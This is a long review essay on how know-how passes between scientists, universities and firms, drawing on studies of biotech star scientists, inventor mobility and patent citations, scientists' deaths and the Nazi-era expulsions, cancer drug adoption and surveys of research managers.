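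In 2001, Zucker and colleagues repeated the analysis for the whole country and largely confirmed the earlier results. Firms that published more with stars had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Untied stars nearby had either no significant effect or one that switched between positive and negative. A measure that was easier to compile also predicted success: the number of articles that a firm's scientists wrote with anyone at the 112 American universities with the most federal research funding. An article with a star predicted more patents than an article with an ordinary professor at one of these universities. For products and employment, the two measures overlapped too much for the researchers to separate their effects.

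A firm that couldn't attract one of the world's few hundred stars could still gain from working with another good university scientist, which makes the results more relevant to fields without obvious stars.

### Most of the stars kept their jobs

*Labor Mobility from Academe to Commerce*, one of the star scientist project's papers, studies a university star's first article written with a firm's employee or as one. The title suggests hiring, but a professor who spends a summer working with a company's chemists, publishes with them and returns to teaching counts as having moved just as much as one who resigns to join the company.

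According to Zucker and colleagues, nearly all the stars who worked with firms kept posts at top universities, and most "wear two hats," as a professor and as a leader or laboratory head at a firm. Few articles came from affiliated stars, those who gave a firm as their address, and one or two firms accounted for most of these articles. When the researchers included all their measures together in the patent calculations, the effect of affiliated stars was negative, which they attribute to the special circumstances of those firms. With so few cases, the data can't show whether employing a star works better than collaborating with one.

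These studies are good evidence that close contact with a star scientist is correlated with a firm's success, but they offer little evidence on whether the scientist has to change employer. Many of the most successful firms got what they needed while the scientist stayed at a university.

A star scientist who holds shares in one company and has an exclusivity agreement with it is almost as unavailable to rival firms as an employee would be. She can keep teaching and publishing, but she can't work part-time in a competitor's laboratory. Joint work of this kind lets the university keep its scientist, but it doesn't necessarily let several firms share her.

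In Japan, professors at the national universities could not start firms on the side, and until the late 1990s financial regulation ruled out the venture funding and early share offerings that American start-ups relied on. Almost all the Japanese firms that adopted biotechnology were therefore established companies. American stars often did their joint research in a firm's laboratory, where the firm could secure the property rights, whereas Japanese firms usually sent their own employees to work in the star's university laboratory.

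Zucker and Darby found that these collaborations had about as large an effect on firms' success in Japan as in the United States. The benefits in Japan were much less concentrated around the universities, because company employees usually visited the scientists and could take what they learned back to another city. This suggests that know-how could reach a firm without the scientist joining it.

### Did the stars make the firms succeed?

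These results are all correlations, and stars did not choose firms at random. A sought-after scientist could pick the most promising company, perhaps one with a better idea, better managers or more money. The best firms would then have the most stars even if the stars contributed nothing. Zucker and Darby's own results show plenty of selection. Stars were more likely to start publishing with a firm if they had more citations, and also if nearby stars with firm ties had become more productive.

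Zucker and colleagues control for a firm's age, its use of gene splicing and its venture funding. They also warn that venture capital may predict success partly because investors are good at picking firms that would succeed anyway. They don't apply this warning to star scientists, although a star who accepts shares as payment is also investing in the company, and probably understands its research better than a financier does.

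Causation may also run from success to joint articles. A firm with money to spare can let its scientists do research worth publishing and can pay a professor to join them. Counting only the articles that appeared before the success would partly address this problem, but people around a firm may clearly see its prospects years before it has a product.

Another objection is that the stars helped firms mainly by impressing investors. Paula Stephan and Stephen Everhart suggested in 1998 that eminent scientists may serve partly to signal a firm's quality when it sells shares to the public. Zucker and colleagues reply that almost every scientist in a top management position at the leading firms had held it since the company began, so the firms had not recruited them for the share sale. But a founder's reputation can impress a company's first backers as easily as its later shareholders. Reputation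 does seem to have been worth money. *Building Dynamic Capabilities* (Rothaermel and Hess, 2007) cites a later study by Stephan and colleagues, in which Nobel laureates raised the share prices of newly public biotechnology firms by considerably more than the firms paid them.

Two other results make it unlikely that signaling explains everything. Firms with ten or more joint articles did much better than firms with fewer, whereas a famous name should impress investors about as much after one article as after ten. Also, the estimated effect of venture funding on patents hardly changed after controlling for scientific ties. The authors infer that venture capitalists in the 1980s paid little attention to the depth of a firm's science. If stars had helped mainly by attracting money, the effects of funding and scientific ties should have been harder to separate.

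In *Company-Scientist Locational Links* (1996), David Audretsch and Paula Stephan used the prospectuses that 54 biotechnology firms issued when they went public in the early 1990s to identify the university scientists connected with each firm. About 70 percent of the links were between a firm and a scientist in different regions. Founders were more likely to live near the company than members of its scientific advisory board were, which makes sense if founders were passing on know-how and advisers were mostly giving opinions or lending their names.

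These distant ties are a bigger problem for the idea that knowledge spreads through a neighborhood than for the idea that it spreads through collaboration. The 2001 study counted an article as linked wherever the star lived, and required only the untied articles to come from the firm's own area. Gittelman (2007), in *Does geography matter for science-based firms?*, also argues that a biotechnology firm can draw on distant knowledge through employees who belong to a wider research community. On this view, a firm needs an employee who can discuss the science in depth with the discoverer, and the discoverer's location matters less.

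Scientific influence may also be a poor guide to which firms will produce valuable inventions. In *Does Good Science Lead to Valuable Knowledge?* (2003), Michelle Gittelman and Bruce Kogut compared the papers and patents of 116 biotechnology firms. Firms that published and collaborated with outside scientists tended to patent more inventions, but firms with more influential papers tended to have less influential patents. This suggests that the research other scientists value most often doesn't lead to useful inventions. People who appeared on both papers and patents helped the most.

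Zucker and colleagues had found that firms whose university collaborations attracted more citations also had better patents, so the two studies partly disagree. Zucker and colleagues looked only at papers a firm wrote with leading universities, while the other study looked at a firm's papers in general. The disagreement still weakens the case that eminence itself helps a firm. A scientist who can turn a result into an invention may be more useful to a firm than a more famous one who can't, and a count of publications does not distinguish between them.

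The last criticism is that star studies generally pay little attention to the rest of the firm. Rothaermel and Hess argue that this can give stars the credit for what their employers or colleagues did. They followed pharmaceutical companies from 1980 to 2001, using data on 135,000 scientists as well as research programs, alliances and acquisitions. The companies' innovations depended on several of these factors at once, and strength in one could make up for weakness in another or increase the other's effect.

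Hess and Rothaermel describe a division of labor between stars and other scientists, citing a study by Furukawa and Goto in which stars wrote a disproportionate share of a company's scientific papers while their less eminent colleagues turned the knowledge into patents. There are also signs in Zucker, Darby and Brewer's data that scientists who weren't stars did influential work. They found 46 active collaborators who had published their first article from a firm, and other scientists cited this group's work as often as that of the university stars.

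Companies still needed the stars, because their own scientists couldn't develop a technique that had never reached them, and in the late 1970s most of the people who could bring them gene splicing were at universities. But somebody at the firm also had to be able to learn it. Every linked article has at least one author from the firm, so when Zucker and her colleagues counted a star's ties to a company, they were also counting the times the company had a scientist good enough to work with the star.

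## What firms learn when they hire inventors

Most star scientists kept their university posts, so studying them doesn't teach us much about hiring. Inventors in industry change employers more often. Economists can use patents to identify when an inventor has moved, then check whether her new employer starts citing the patents she filed at the old one.

They also need to know how often the new employer would have cited those patents without hiring her. The usual way to estimate this comes from research on whether knowledge stays near where it originated.

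### Control patents and their critics

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson asked whether inventors learn more from neighbors than from people far away. Counting local citations can't answer this, because if most chip designers work in one valley, most citations to a chip patent will come from that valley even if the designers there never speak to each other.

They therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They left out citations that companies made to their own patents. The citing patents were up to twice as likely as the controls to come from the same state as the original, and up to six times as likely to come from the same metropolitan area. If knowledge did not travel better over short distances, the two groups should have been equally likely to come from the original's area.

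Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes used to choose controls were too broad. Suppose one class covers both surgical lasers and laser printers, and most makers of surgical lasers are in Boston. The patents that cite a Boston surgical laser patent will be for other surgical lasers, so most of them will also come from Boston, while the controls will include printer patents from all over the country. The citations will look local even if nobody has learned anything from a neighbor. The same objection applies to most studies of hiring, because they choose their controls in the same way.

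### Local knowledge and local job changes

In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut repeated the comparison for semiconductors, region by region. They found that knowledge flowed locally in only a few regions, most notably Silicon Valley, and those were the regions where engineers often moved between local firms. AnnaLee Saxenian, in a history of the valley that Singh and Agrawal quote, reports that yearly staff turnover at its electronics firms averaged more than 35 percent in the 1970s and was as high as 59 percent at small firms.

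This fits the idea that engineers carry know-how from job to job. But Silicon Valley differs from other regions in many ways, and a place where engineers talk freely with people at other companies may also be one where they change jobs easily. Comparing regions can't show whether the talk or the job changes spread the knowledge.

Breschi and Lissoni (2005), in *"Cross-Firm" Inventors and Social Networks*, examined 366 patents by Italian inventors and the 483 citations those patents received from other Italian organizations. They checked whether the same person appeared on both the citing and the cited patent, which was true of 76 of the citing patents but only 17 of the controls. They also mapped who had patented with whom. An inventor who has patented with teams at two firms links those teams, so people who have never met may be only a step or two apart in this network.

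The table shows the share of citing and control patents that came from the same place as the original patent, first for all pairs and then without the pairs with personal links.

| Pairs included | Same city: citing / control | Same region: citing / control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% / 17.4% | 53.8% / 40.6% |
| Without pairs that share an inventor | 12.5% / 12.5% | 46.1% / 37.8% |
| Also without pairs linked through co-inventors | 8.5% / 10.9% | 40.2% / 33.8% |

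At the city level, the whole local effect came from inventors who had patented for more than one organization. About 90 percent of those who had patented for two organizations never changed city, so their knowledge stayed there. At the regional level, some local effect remained even without the co-inventor links. The sample is small, and 45 percent of the original patents came from Lombardy, so a few prolific inventors could have strongly influenced the result.

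Breschi and Lissoni later studied American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2009) reports that nearness mattered much less once the analysis accounted for moves and co-inventor ties. An earlier paper on American inventors in these fields, *Mobility of inventors and the geography of knowledge spillovers* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2006), argues, in reply to Thompson and Fox-Kean, that closeness in technology is partly a sign of closeness between people. If so, a control from a very narrow technology class may come from the cited inventor's own circle, and the comparison will hide some of the knowledge that passes between acquaintances.

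These results are good evidence that knowledge moves with people, but weaker evidence that it moves through hiring. Breschi and Lissoni could not tell whether an inventor who patented for two companies had left one for the other or was a professor or consultant who sold work to both.

### Knowledge that goes back to the old address

If an inventor's contacts matter more than her employer in spreading knowledge, her former neighbors should keep learning from her after she moves away. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2003) tested this in *Gone But Not Forgotten*, using North American inventors who had moved between metropolitan areas. They examined citations to patents the inventors filed after moving, excluding citations by the inventors themselves or by the company that owned the patent.

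For patents filed in 1990, about 5.1 percent of the citing patents came from the city the inventor had left, compared with 3.4 percent of the control patents, which made the citing patents 50 percent more likely to come from there. The advantage of the inventor's current city was about twice as large. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that friendships and working relationships survive a move and continue to carry knowledge. *The geography of knowledge spillovers* (Breschi, Lenzi and colleagues, 2010) likewise found that networks of inventors carry knowledge to both the old location and the new one.

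Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection applies here too. An inventor's old city may specialize in her narrow subject, and its engineers might have cited her new patents without knowing her. It is harder to explain this way why having lived in the same city, now or in the past, raised the chance of a citation proportionately more between technology fields than within one. Agrawal and colleagues had predicted this difference, because people in the same field can keep up with each other through journals and conferences, while people in different fields may need to know each other to hear about the work.

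People in the old city don't employ the inventor who left, so whatever they learn from her reaches them without a hire.

### How much more a firm uses a recruit's ideas

Singh and Agrawal asked how much more a company uses an inventor's earlier ideas after hiring her. They started with 3,976 American patents, filed from 1981 to 1990, whose sole inventor later moved to another firm. They matched each one with a control patent from the same technology class and year, by an inventor at a different firm who did not move. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of the next 12 years.

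Earlier studies usually compared the two groups only after the move. On that comparison, the hiring firm cites its recruits' patents 566 percent more often than the control patents. But that figure partly reflects the interest firms already had in their future recruits' work, since they tend to hire people whose inventions are unusually good or especially relevant to their plans.

The average yearly citations per patent from the hiring firm show how large the earlier interest was.

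| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | 0.0246 |

The rates look small because they count citations from one firm to one patent. For every 1,000 patents by its future recruits, a firm made about 14 citations a year before hiring them and 40 a year afterward.

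The gap between the groups was 0.0335 after the move, but 0.0089 of it had existed before. The difference-in-differences design subtracts the earlier gap, which leaves 0.0246, so the older method overstates the effect by about a third in absolute terms. Expressed in percentages, the correction looks larger than it is, because the 566 percent is relative to the controls' very low rate, while the design's results are relative to the recruits' own earlier rate.

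The rise from 0.0140 to 0.0396 is a 183 percent increase in average citations, or 176 percent after subtracting the small rise in citations to the controls. The paper reports the 183 percent alongside its headline figure of 202 percent, which comes from a regression that compares each patent with itself over time. The regression also adjusts for the patent's age and the calendar year, since the patents were of different ages when their inventors moved. It gives an estimated effect of 0.0283 citations a year, which is 202 percent of 0.0140. This is larger than the raw rise because it is measured against what the firm would have been expected to cite without the move, rather than what it cited before.

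One remaining warning sign was that the hiring firms' citations to their future recruits had already begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move. Singh and Agrawal therefore chose stricter controls, also matching patents on the inventor's experience and on how often the hiring firm and everyone else had cited them before the move. The early rise disappeared, and the estimate hardly changed, at 0.0296. But they could find such a match for only 2,543 of the original 3,976 patents, and the unmatched patents tended to be the ones cited most before the move.

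Even the stricter controls can't rule out that a firm hired an expert just as it entered her field and would have used her ideas anyway, so the authors prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. They also warn that the effect might be smaller for inventors whom firms have not yet recruited.

The recruits' ideas were already public, because a patent has to describe its invention. The hiring firms could have read the patents at any time, but they used them much more after the inventor arrived. This suggests publication alone had left some of the ideas underused, at least by these firms. The study did not compare recruits with consultants, so it can't show whether a consulting contract with the same inventor would have worked as well.

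### Who uses the ideas

When a firm cites an inventor's earlier patents more often after hiring her, economists often call this learning by hiring, meaning that her knowledge spreads to other people in the firm. Song, Almeida and Wu's 2003 study of when firms learn from the people they hire is a well-known example. But these citations will also rise if the recruit continues her old line of work at the new firm, even if none of her colleagues learns anything.

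Singh and Agrawal separated the two by checking who was listed on the citing patents. Using the stricter controls, they divided the increase of 0.0296 citations a year as follows.

- The recruit was among the inventors on the citing patent: 0.0135, or 46 percent.
- The recruit was not, but someone who had previously patented with her was: 0.0066, or 22 percent.
- Neither the recruit nor any past collaborator was on the patent: 0.0095, or 32 percent.

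So almost half the increase comes from the recruit's reuse of her own earlier ideas, and only about a third from people with no record of working with her. The firm keeps what her colleagues have learned from her even if she leaves. But if it depends on her to apply her ideas, a rival can hire her away, and she can use the threat of leaving to claim much of the ideas' value in pay.

The hired inventor accounted for about half of the increased use just after she arrived, and for more than a third of it for at least eight years. Her share fell only a little, though we might expect it to shrink quickly as her colleagues catch up.

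This doesn't mean the firm is bad at sharing knowledge. Explaining a technique takes time from both the teacher and the learner, and it may take less time to let the recruit do the work herself. Singh and Agrawal advise managers to intervene only if they have reason to think employees share less than would be good for the firm.

The division also probably understates how much other people learn. When a recruit and three new colleagues patent something together, the whole citation counts as hers, although the colleagues may have learned her technique while working on it. The middle group can include people at the new firm who learned her ideas by patenting with her once and later used them without her, which is a clear case of learning by hiring. So the 32 percent is better read as the share that spread beyond her immediate circle than as everything the firm learned.

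### What the citations leave out

All these studies depend on patent citations, and the errors in citations don't simply cancel out. Roach and Cohen looked for errors of omission, where knowledge moves but nobody cites its source, and errors of commission, where somebody cites a document for reasons that have little to do with learning from it.

The citations in their data missed what firms get from consulting and joint research. They also missed public research that contributed to a firm's own basic research, which rarely leads to a patent, or that helped the firm finish a project it had already started. The agreement with managers' reports about open channels came from citations to papers and other non-patent documents. Citations to patents, which the studies of hiring count, weren't significantly related to either the open or the private channels, although they rose somewhat with managers'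 overall reports of using public research.

Some of the errors of commission came from business strategy. Firms that cited a lot of earlier work also cited more public research, whether or not their managers reported using more of it. Firms that relied on secrecy cited fewer papers. Laboratories with more PhD scientists cited many more papers than their reported use of public research would predict, perhaps because academics learn to cite generously. Patent examiners add about 40 percent of the citations in patents, but when Roach and Cohen removed these from a later sample, the remaining citations matched reported use no better.

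They studied knowledge passing from public research to firms, so we can only infer the effect on the hiring studies. Comparing a firm's citations before and after an inventor joins should largely cancel out its steady habits, such as citing excessively. The errors that matter are those that change when the recruit arrives or that affect some channels more than others. They bias the results in different directions depending on what we want to know.

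A citation-based estimate of the total effect of hiring may be too low, because a recruit who answers questions or warns colleagues about approaches that won't work can transfer a lot of knowledge without prompting a citation. It may also be too high, because she may cite her old patents when she knows them well, even if the new invention draws little on them. It isn't clear which error is larger.

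Both errors make the recruit's share of the increase look too high, because citation counts leave out what colleagues learn from her in conversation and include her habitual citations of her own work.

If citations miss what consultants and research partners pass on, citation studies will understate those channels and overstate the need for a job change. These studies are therefore poor evidence that the holder of the know-how has to join the firm, even where their estimates of hiring's effect are sound.

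Patent data also show a move only if the inventor patents both before and after it. Singh and Agrawal give the example of a recruit who becomes a technical manager and spends her time teaching others. The data omit her, though she may be the purest case of learning by hiring.

### What the old employer loses

A firm that loses an inventor doesn't necessarily lose as much as her new employer gains. Her former colleagues may still know how to do her work, and the firm still owns the patents. Singh and Agrawal point out that her later work could make those patents more valuable to license or sell, and that she may pass on ideas from her new job to friends at the old one. But the persistence of her role at the new firm suggests that knowledge spreads slowly beyond the person who holds it. If so, her former colleagues may never have learned much of what she knew, in which case the old firm loses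 know-how as well as labor when she leaves.

In *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows*, Dindaroğlu (2014) tried to estimate the gains and losses from the market value of American manufacturing firms' stock and debt. He compared firms' values with the rate at which scientists and engineers were changing jobs in the same industry or state. To help separate cause from coincidence, he used differences in how strictly states enforced noncompete agreements.

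Firms with a lot of related research around them gained when more people changed jobs, presumably because there was more knowledge worth hiring for. For a firm with an average amount of such research around it, a one-percentage-point rise in the local rate of job changes brought a gain worth up to 6.5 percent of market value. All firms also lost value from the same job changes, and the loss was larger in more competitive industries. For the average firm, the gain and the loss were about equal. Firms with little outside research to draw on lost more than they gained.

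These figures describe how a busy job market affects the firms in it, which are usually hiring people as well as losing them. Dindaroğlu did not observe any firm's own departures, so although firms break even on average, a company whose best engineer leaves for a rival may lose more than the rival gains, especially if it can't hire a replacement who knows the same things.

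## Evidence from moves, deaths and expulsions of scientists

Studies of hiring can't rule out that a firm would have used its recruits' ideas without hiring them. Studies of moves between universities have a similar problem, because a scientist may leave a city where companies have already lost interest in her work.

A sudden death, such as from a heart attack, doesn't depend on whether a scientist's field is about to grow or shrink. If her colleagues' output then falls compared with that of similar scientists, her absence is the likely cause. The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists from 1933 allows the same inference, because the government selected them by ancestry and not by how their research was going.

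The studies of deaths and of dismissals within Germany have this advantage. A study of chemists who fled to the United States has part of it, since the Nazis forced the chemists out but did not decide where they went or what they worked on next. Two other studies, one of scientists who changed universities and one of new cancer drugs, lack it. They compare places or periods and, like the studies of inventors who changed firms, depend on well-chosen comparison groups.

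### When scientists change universities

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) followed 9,483 elite academic life scientists in the United States. Scientists qualified as elite through unusually large grants, many citations or patents, or major honors. These criteria selected roughly the top 5 percent of the field, a much broader group than the stars of the biotechnology studies. Of these scientists, 2,894 moved to another American university at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

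The researchers counted citations only to articles and patents from before the move, because a better laboratory at the new university could not have improved work that already existed. They matched each article with one from the same journal and year that had a similar citation history and an elite author who had not moved. They matched patents similarly. They also excluded self-citations, so any increase in citations from the new location came from other people.

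They measured academic use by citations in articles, about 95 percent of which came from other academics, and industrial use by citations in patents, more than 80 percent of which came from firms. The table shows how citations per year to each article or patent changed after the move, compared with its match.

| Type of citation | From the old location | From the new location |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing articles | +0.026 (not clearly different from zero) | +0.069 |
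| Patents citing articles | −0.026 | +0.007 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

For every 1,000 articles by scientists who moved, researchers near the new university made about 69 more citations a year, and researchers near the old one made no fewer. For every 1,000 of the scientists' patents, inventors near the old university made about 121 fewer citations a year. That is a large drop, because before the move 1,000 of these patents had received an average of only 370 citations from the area in total, which is about three years of the decline.

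Academics at the old location kept citing the scientist's articles after she left, but local use of her work in patents fell. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that most firms have limited absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, understand and use outside knowledge. An academic in the same field can work from the article, but a firm may need long conversations with the scientist to turn her result into a product, and these are easier when she works nearby.

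The study excluded scientists who left universities for industry. When a scientist moved, firms near the old university therefore lost a nearby researcher, and in some cases perhaps a consultant, but not a full-time employee. If the move caused the drop in patent citations, those firms had benefited from contact with a scientist they did not employ.

The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. Patent-to-patent citations began to fall at the old location almost four years before the move, though this early decline was small and imprecisely measured. Perhaps some scientists left because local companies had stopped using their ideas. The movers' patents and the comparison patents were also matched less closely on local citations than on citations overall. Before the move, the comparison patents had already received about 50% more citations from their home areas than the movers' patents had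 from theirs.

The increase at the new location has a similar problem. Academics there began citing the scientist more about two years before she arrived, probably because universities recruit people whose work their staff already know. Movers' articles started with about 1.8 times as many citations from the new location as the comparison articles had from a randomly chosen place, and ended the study with more than twice as many.

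Academics at the old location may also have kept citing the articles without using them much. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that researchers sometimes cite a well-known paper out of courtesy or habit. The difference between academic and industrial use may therefore be smaller than the difference in citations.

The gain at the new location was 0.164 citations a year for articles published from 1995 on, compared with 0.046 for earlier ones. These estimates give no sign that the internet made a scientist's presence less important by letting anyone find her articles. They also don't show that it made presence more valuable, since other things changed over the same period.

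### What coauthors lose when a star dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had coauthored papers with these scientists and compared them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died.

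After the star's death, the coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8 percent, with articles weighted by the journal's influence. Some of this was the loss of articles they would have written with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered.

The size of the loss depended on the coauthors' research topics, and apparently not on their location. The quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost over a tenth of their output in addition to what the other coauthors lost. The roughly 12 percent who worked at the star's own institution lost no more than the others. Coauthors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, where the least involved contributors usually go, showed no net loss.

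Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. Coauthors of especially highly cited stars seemed to lose more, while those of especially well-funded stars did not. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main public funder, the National Institutes of Health, also didn't lose more, though they should have if the stars had been helping them get grants and not giving them ideas. Azoulay and colleagues can't exclude other kinds of help, such as influence over journal editors.

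Most of these coauthors benefited from the star without needing to share an employer with her. On average, they had last published with her nine years before she died. This supports the claim that contact with an expert provides something her publications don't, and it counts against the idea that the contact must happen within one organization. However, the comparison within institutions is less reliable than it looks, because a university may compensate for the loss of a star by giving her remaining colleagues extra support.

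The study also measures the effect of losing continuing contact with a star, which is different from the transfer of a finished technique. After the star died, her articles were still available and her coauthors presumably still knew the methods they had learned from her, but they could no longer get her new ideas or her opinion of theirs. A group that wants to adopt one established method may not need this kind of contact.

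### Newcomers who wait for the star to go

A star scientist who helps her coauthors can discourage other researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how research areas changed after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The title comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

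For each article that a star had led in her last five years, the researchers used a computer program to find other articles on the same narrow topic. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. Because the subfields were based on topic rather than on citations or collaboration, they could include people who shared the star's interests but had never worked with her.

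After a star died, her collaborators published less in her subfields, but other scientists published markedly more, enough for these subfields to grow compared with those whose stars had lived. Most of the new contributors came from other fields rather than from among her old rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were especially likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on her own subject. After a star's death, they mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer entered where her collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication.

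Just over half of these scientists died after a long illness. Their colleagues could anticipate the death, so some of the changes may have begun before it. But the illnesses were unrelated to the prospects of the research, so these deaths keep most of the value of sudden ones as evidence. The researchers warn against applying the result to fields organized very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where teams are huge.

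The two studies of deaths are compatible. A star's ideas make the people around her more productive, while her standing keeps people with other ideas away. So a method's rapid spread while its inventor is around doesn't show that it is the best one available, because some of its competitors may not have been tried.

### Dismissed colleagues in Nazi Germany

If professors learn from nearby colleagues, they should do worse work after losing them. Waldinger (2012) tested this in *Peer effects in science* by studying physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. The dismissals of 1933 and 1934 removed 13 to 18 percent of university researchers, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of the study. Some departments lost more than half their academics and others none, even within the same university. Those dismissed included several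 Nobel laureates.

Waldinger found no evidence that losing colleagues from their departments made the professors who stayed less productive, even when those colleagues were scientists of very high quality.

The result agrees with the finding that a star's coauthors at her own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Scientists may still learn from each other. According to the summary of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, and the quality of the local faculty mattered a lot to doctoral students. An established professor can get help from colleagues in other cities, while a student may know hardly anyone outside the department.

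Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, mention later work by Waldinger showing that German departments with dismissals produced much less research as a whole for a long time afterward. This was because they hired weaker scientists as replacements, not because the remaining professors became less productive without their former colleagues.

Waldinger's data end in 1938, about five years after the first dismissals. Scientists whose coauthors died suddenly took three or four years to show a clear decline, so his study could have missed part of an effect that built up slowly. It is still good evidence against a large, immediate loss.

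### Chemists who reached the United States

Moser and colleagues asked whether American inventors became more active in the fields of chemists who arrived after the same expulsion. Germany and Austria dismissed 93 academic chemists between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of them went on to work in the United States.

The study covered 166 technology classes in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria held American patents. In 60 of these classes, at least one of those chemists had emigrated to the United States. In the other 106, none had. Americans could read the chemists' patents in both groups of classes, but they could also meet some of the chemists in the first group.

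After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. This figure would be too high if the émigrés chose fields that were about to grow anyway, and too low if anti-Semitism kept them out of the most promising ones. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

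To deal with this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held American patents before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would work. The chemists could not have chosen those fields with the American market after 1933 in mind. This instrumental-variable method gave an increase of 71 percent, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Of the researchers' checks, allowing for each field's own trend before 1933 reduced the estimate most, so some of these fields may already have been growing faster. Only 13 of the émigrés held American patents. Younger refugee chemists were working in the same fields and may account for some of the increase.

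The increase in American patenting came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. Similarly, students in Germany depended on the scientists around them, while established professors did not. In both cases, an expert's presence seems to have mattered most to people new to the subject.

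The knowledge also spread beyond the people who worked directly with an émigré. The émigrés' co-inventors became active in these fields mainly after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. The co-inventors' other collaborators also patented much more in these fields, and continued into the 1960s. Moser and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the time the émigrés took to pass on what they knew.

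Newcomers entered a field when the émigrés arrived, whereas in the life sciences they entered after a star had died. The two findings differ possibly because the refugees came without the allies and position that make an established leader hard to challenge. Neither study tests this explanation.

These results show that having the émigré chemists in the country led to inventions that their patents alone had not. The chemists changed country, employer and colleagues at once, so the results can't show which change mattered.

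### Faster, or possible at all

An expert may speed up a method's spread among people who would have adopted it anyway, or she may make adoption possible for people who would otherwise never have managed it. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to follow people who had no contact with her and see whether they catch up.

Leila Agha and David Molitor did this for 21 new cancer drugs in *The Local Influence of Pioneer Investigators on Technology Adoption* (2018). Before a drug goes on sale, physicians test it in clinical trials and publish the results. Agha and Molitor checked whether patients were more likely to get a new drug if they lived in the same region as the physician who had led its trial. Doctors in some regions are quick to adopt every new treatment, so Agha and Molitor compared a region's use of its own investigator's drug with its use of the others. They could do this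 because the lead investigators for different drugs worked in different places.

At first, patients in the lead investigator's region were 36 percent more likely to receive the drug than patients elsewhere. For example, if 10 percent of suitable patients elsewhere received it, 13.6 percent in that region did. The gap closed within four years. The influence of especially prominent investigators extended further than that of less prominent ones.

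These investigators affected how soon patients got the drug, but not how widely doctors eventually used it. Doctors in other regions had the published results and reached the same level of use without the investigator nearby. The study does not use a death or an expulsion, so the investigator's influence may not explain the whole early gap. For example, a region that specializes in one type of cancer might both produce the trial's leader and adopt the drug first.

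A new drug is also unusually easy to adopt, because the manufacturer has already put the hardest know-how into the product and supplies instructions on the dose. The doctor mainly has to decide whether the drug is worth using, and a respected colleague's opinion can speed up that decision. Contact mattered more for the first builders of the TEA laser, whose lasers did not work until they had dealt with someone who already had a working one.

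A technique that once required contact with an expert can stop requiring it. Once firms were selling finished TEA lasers, a laboratory could buy one without visiting anybody, though an expert might still have helped it choose the right model or get results sooner. Contact is therefore most likely to be essential during the codification lag, before good instructions or a finished product exist.

Most of the other studies can't separate effects on how fast knowledge spreads from effects on how far it eventually spreads. Without the émigrés, American inventors might have moved into the same fields a decade later. The academics who began citing an elite scientist's old articles when she joined a nearby university might eventually have found those articles even if she hadn't moved.

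A delay can still harm patients. A patient with advanced cancer may die before her region catches up. And if a better drug comes out after three years, doctors in the slower regions may never use the first one as much as the investigator's neighbors did, even though they could have prescribed it all along.

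## Publications compared with people

Doctors far from a cancer drug's lead investigator ended up prescribing it as much as doctors nearby, so published results can eventually reach people who never meet the author. In a large survey of American manufacturers, industrial research managers rated papers and reports above every kind of personal contact, and far above hiring.

### What research managers reported

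Wesley Cohen and his colleagues ran the Carnegie Mellon Survey in 1994. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh used it to study how public research, meaning research at universities and government laboratories, influences industry. They had 1,267 responses from managers of company laboratories across American manufacturing. Each manager rated how important ten channels for learning about public research had been to a major project the laboratory had recently finished.

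| Channel from public research | Managers who rated it at least moderately important |
|---|---|
| Publications and reports | 41% |
| Informal contact | 36% |
| Conferences and meetings | 35% |
| Consulting | 32% |
| Contract research | 21% |
| Recently hired graduates | 20% |
| Joint and cooperative projects | 18% |
| Patents | 18% |
| Licenses | 10% |
| Temporary exchanges of staff | 6% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that know-how moves mainly with people, and stronger evidence against the claim that the holder has to change employer. Managers were twice as likely to rate publications important as to rate hiring important. Informal contact and consulting, which need a person but not a new job, ranked close behind publications.

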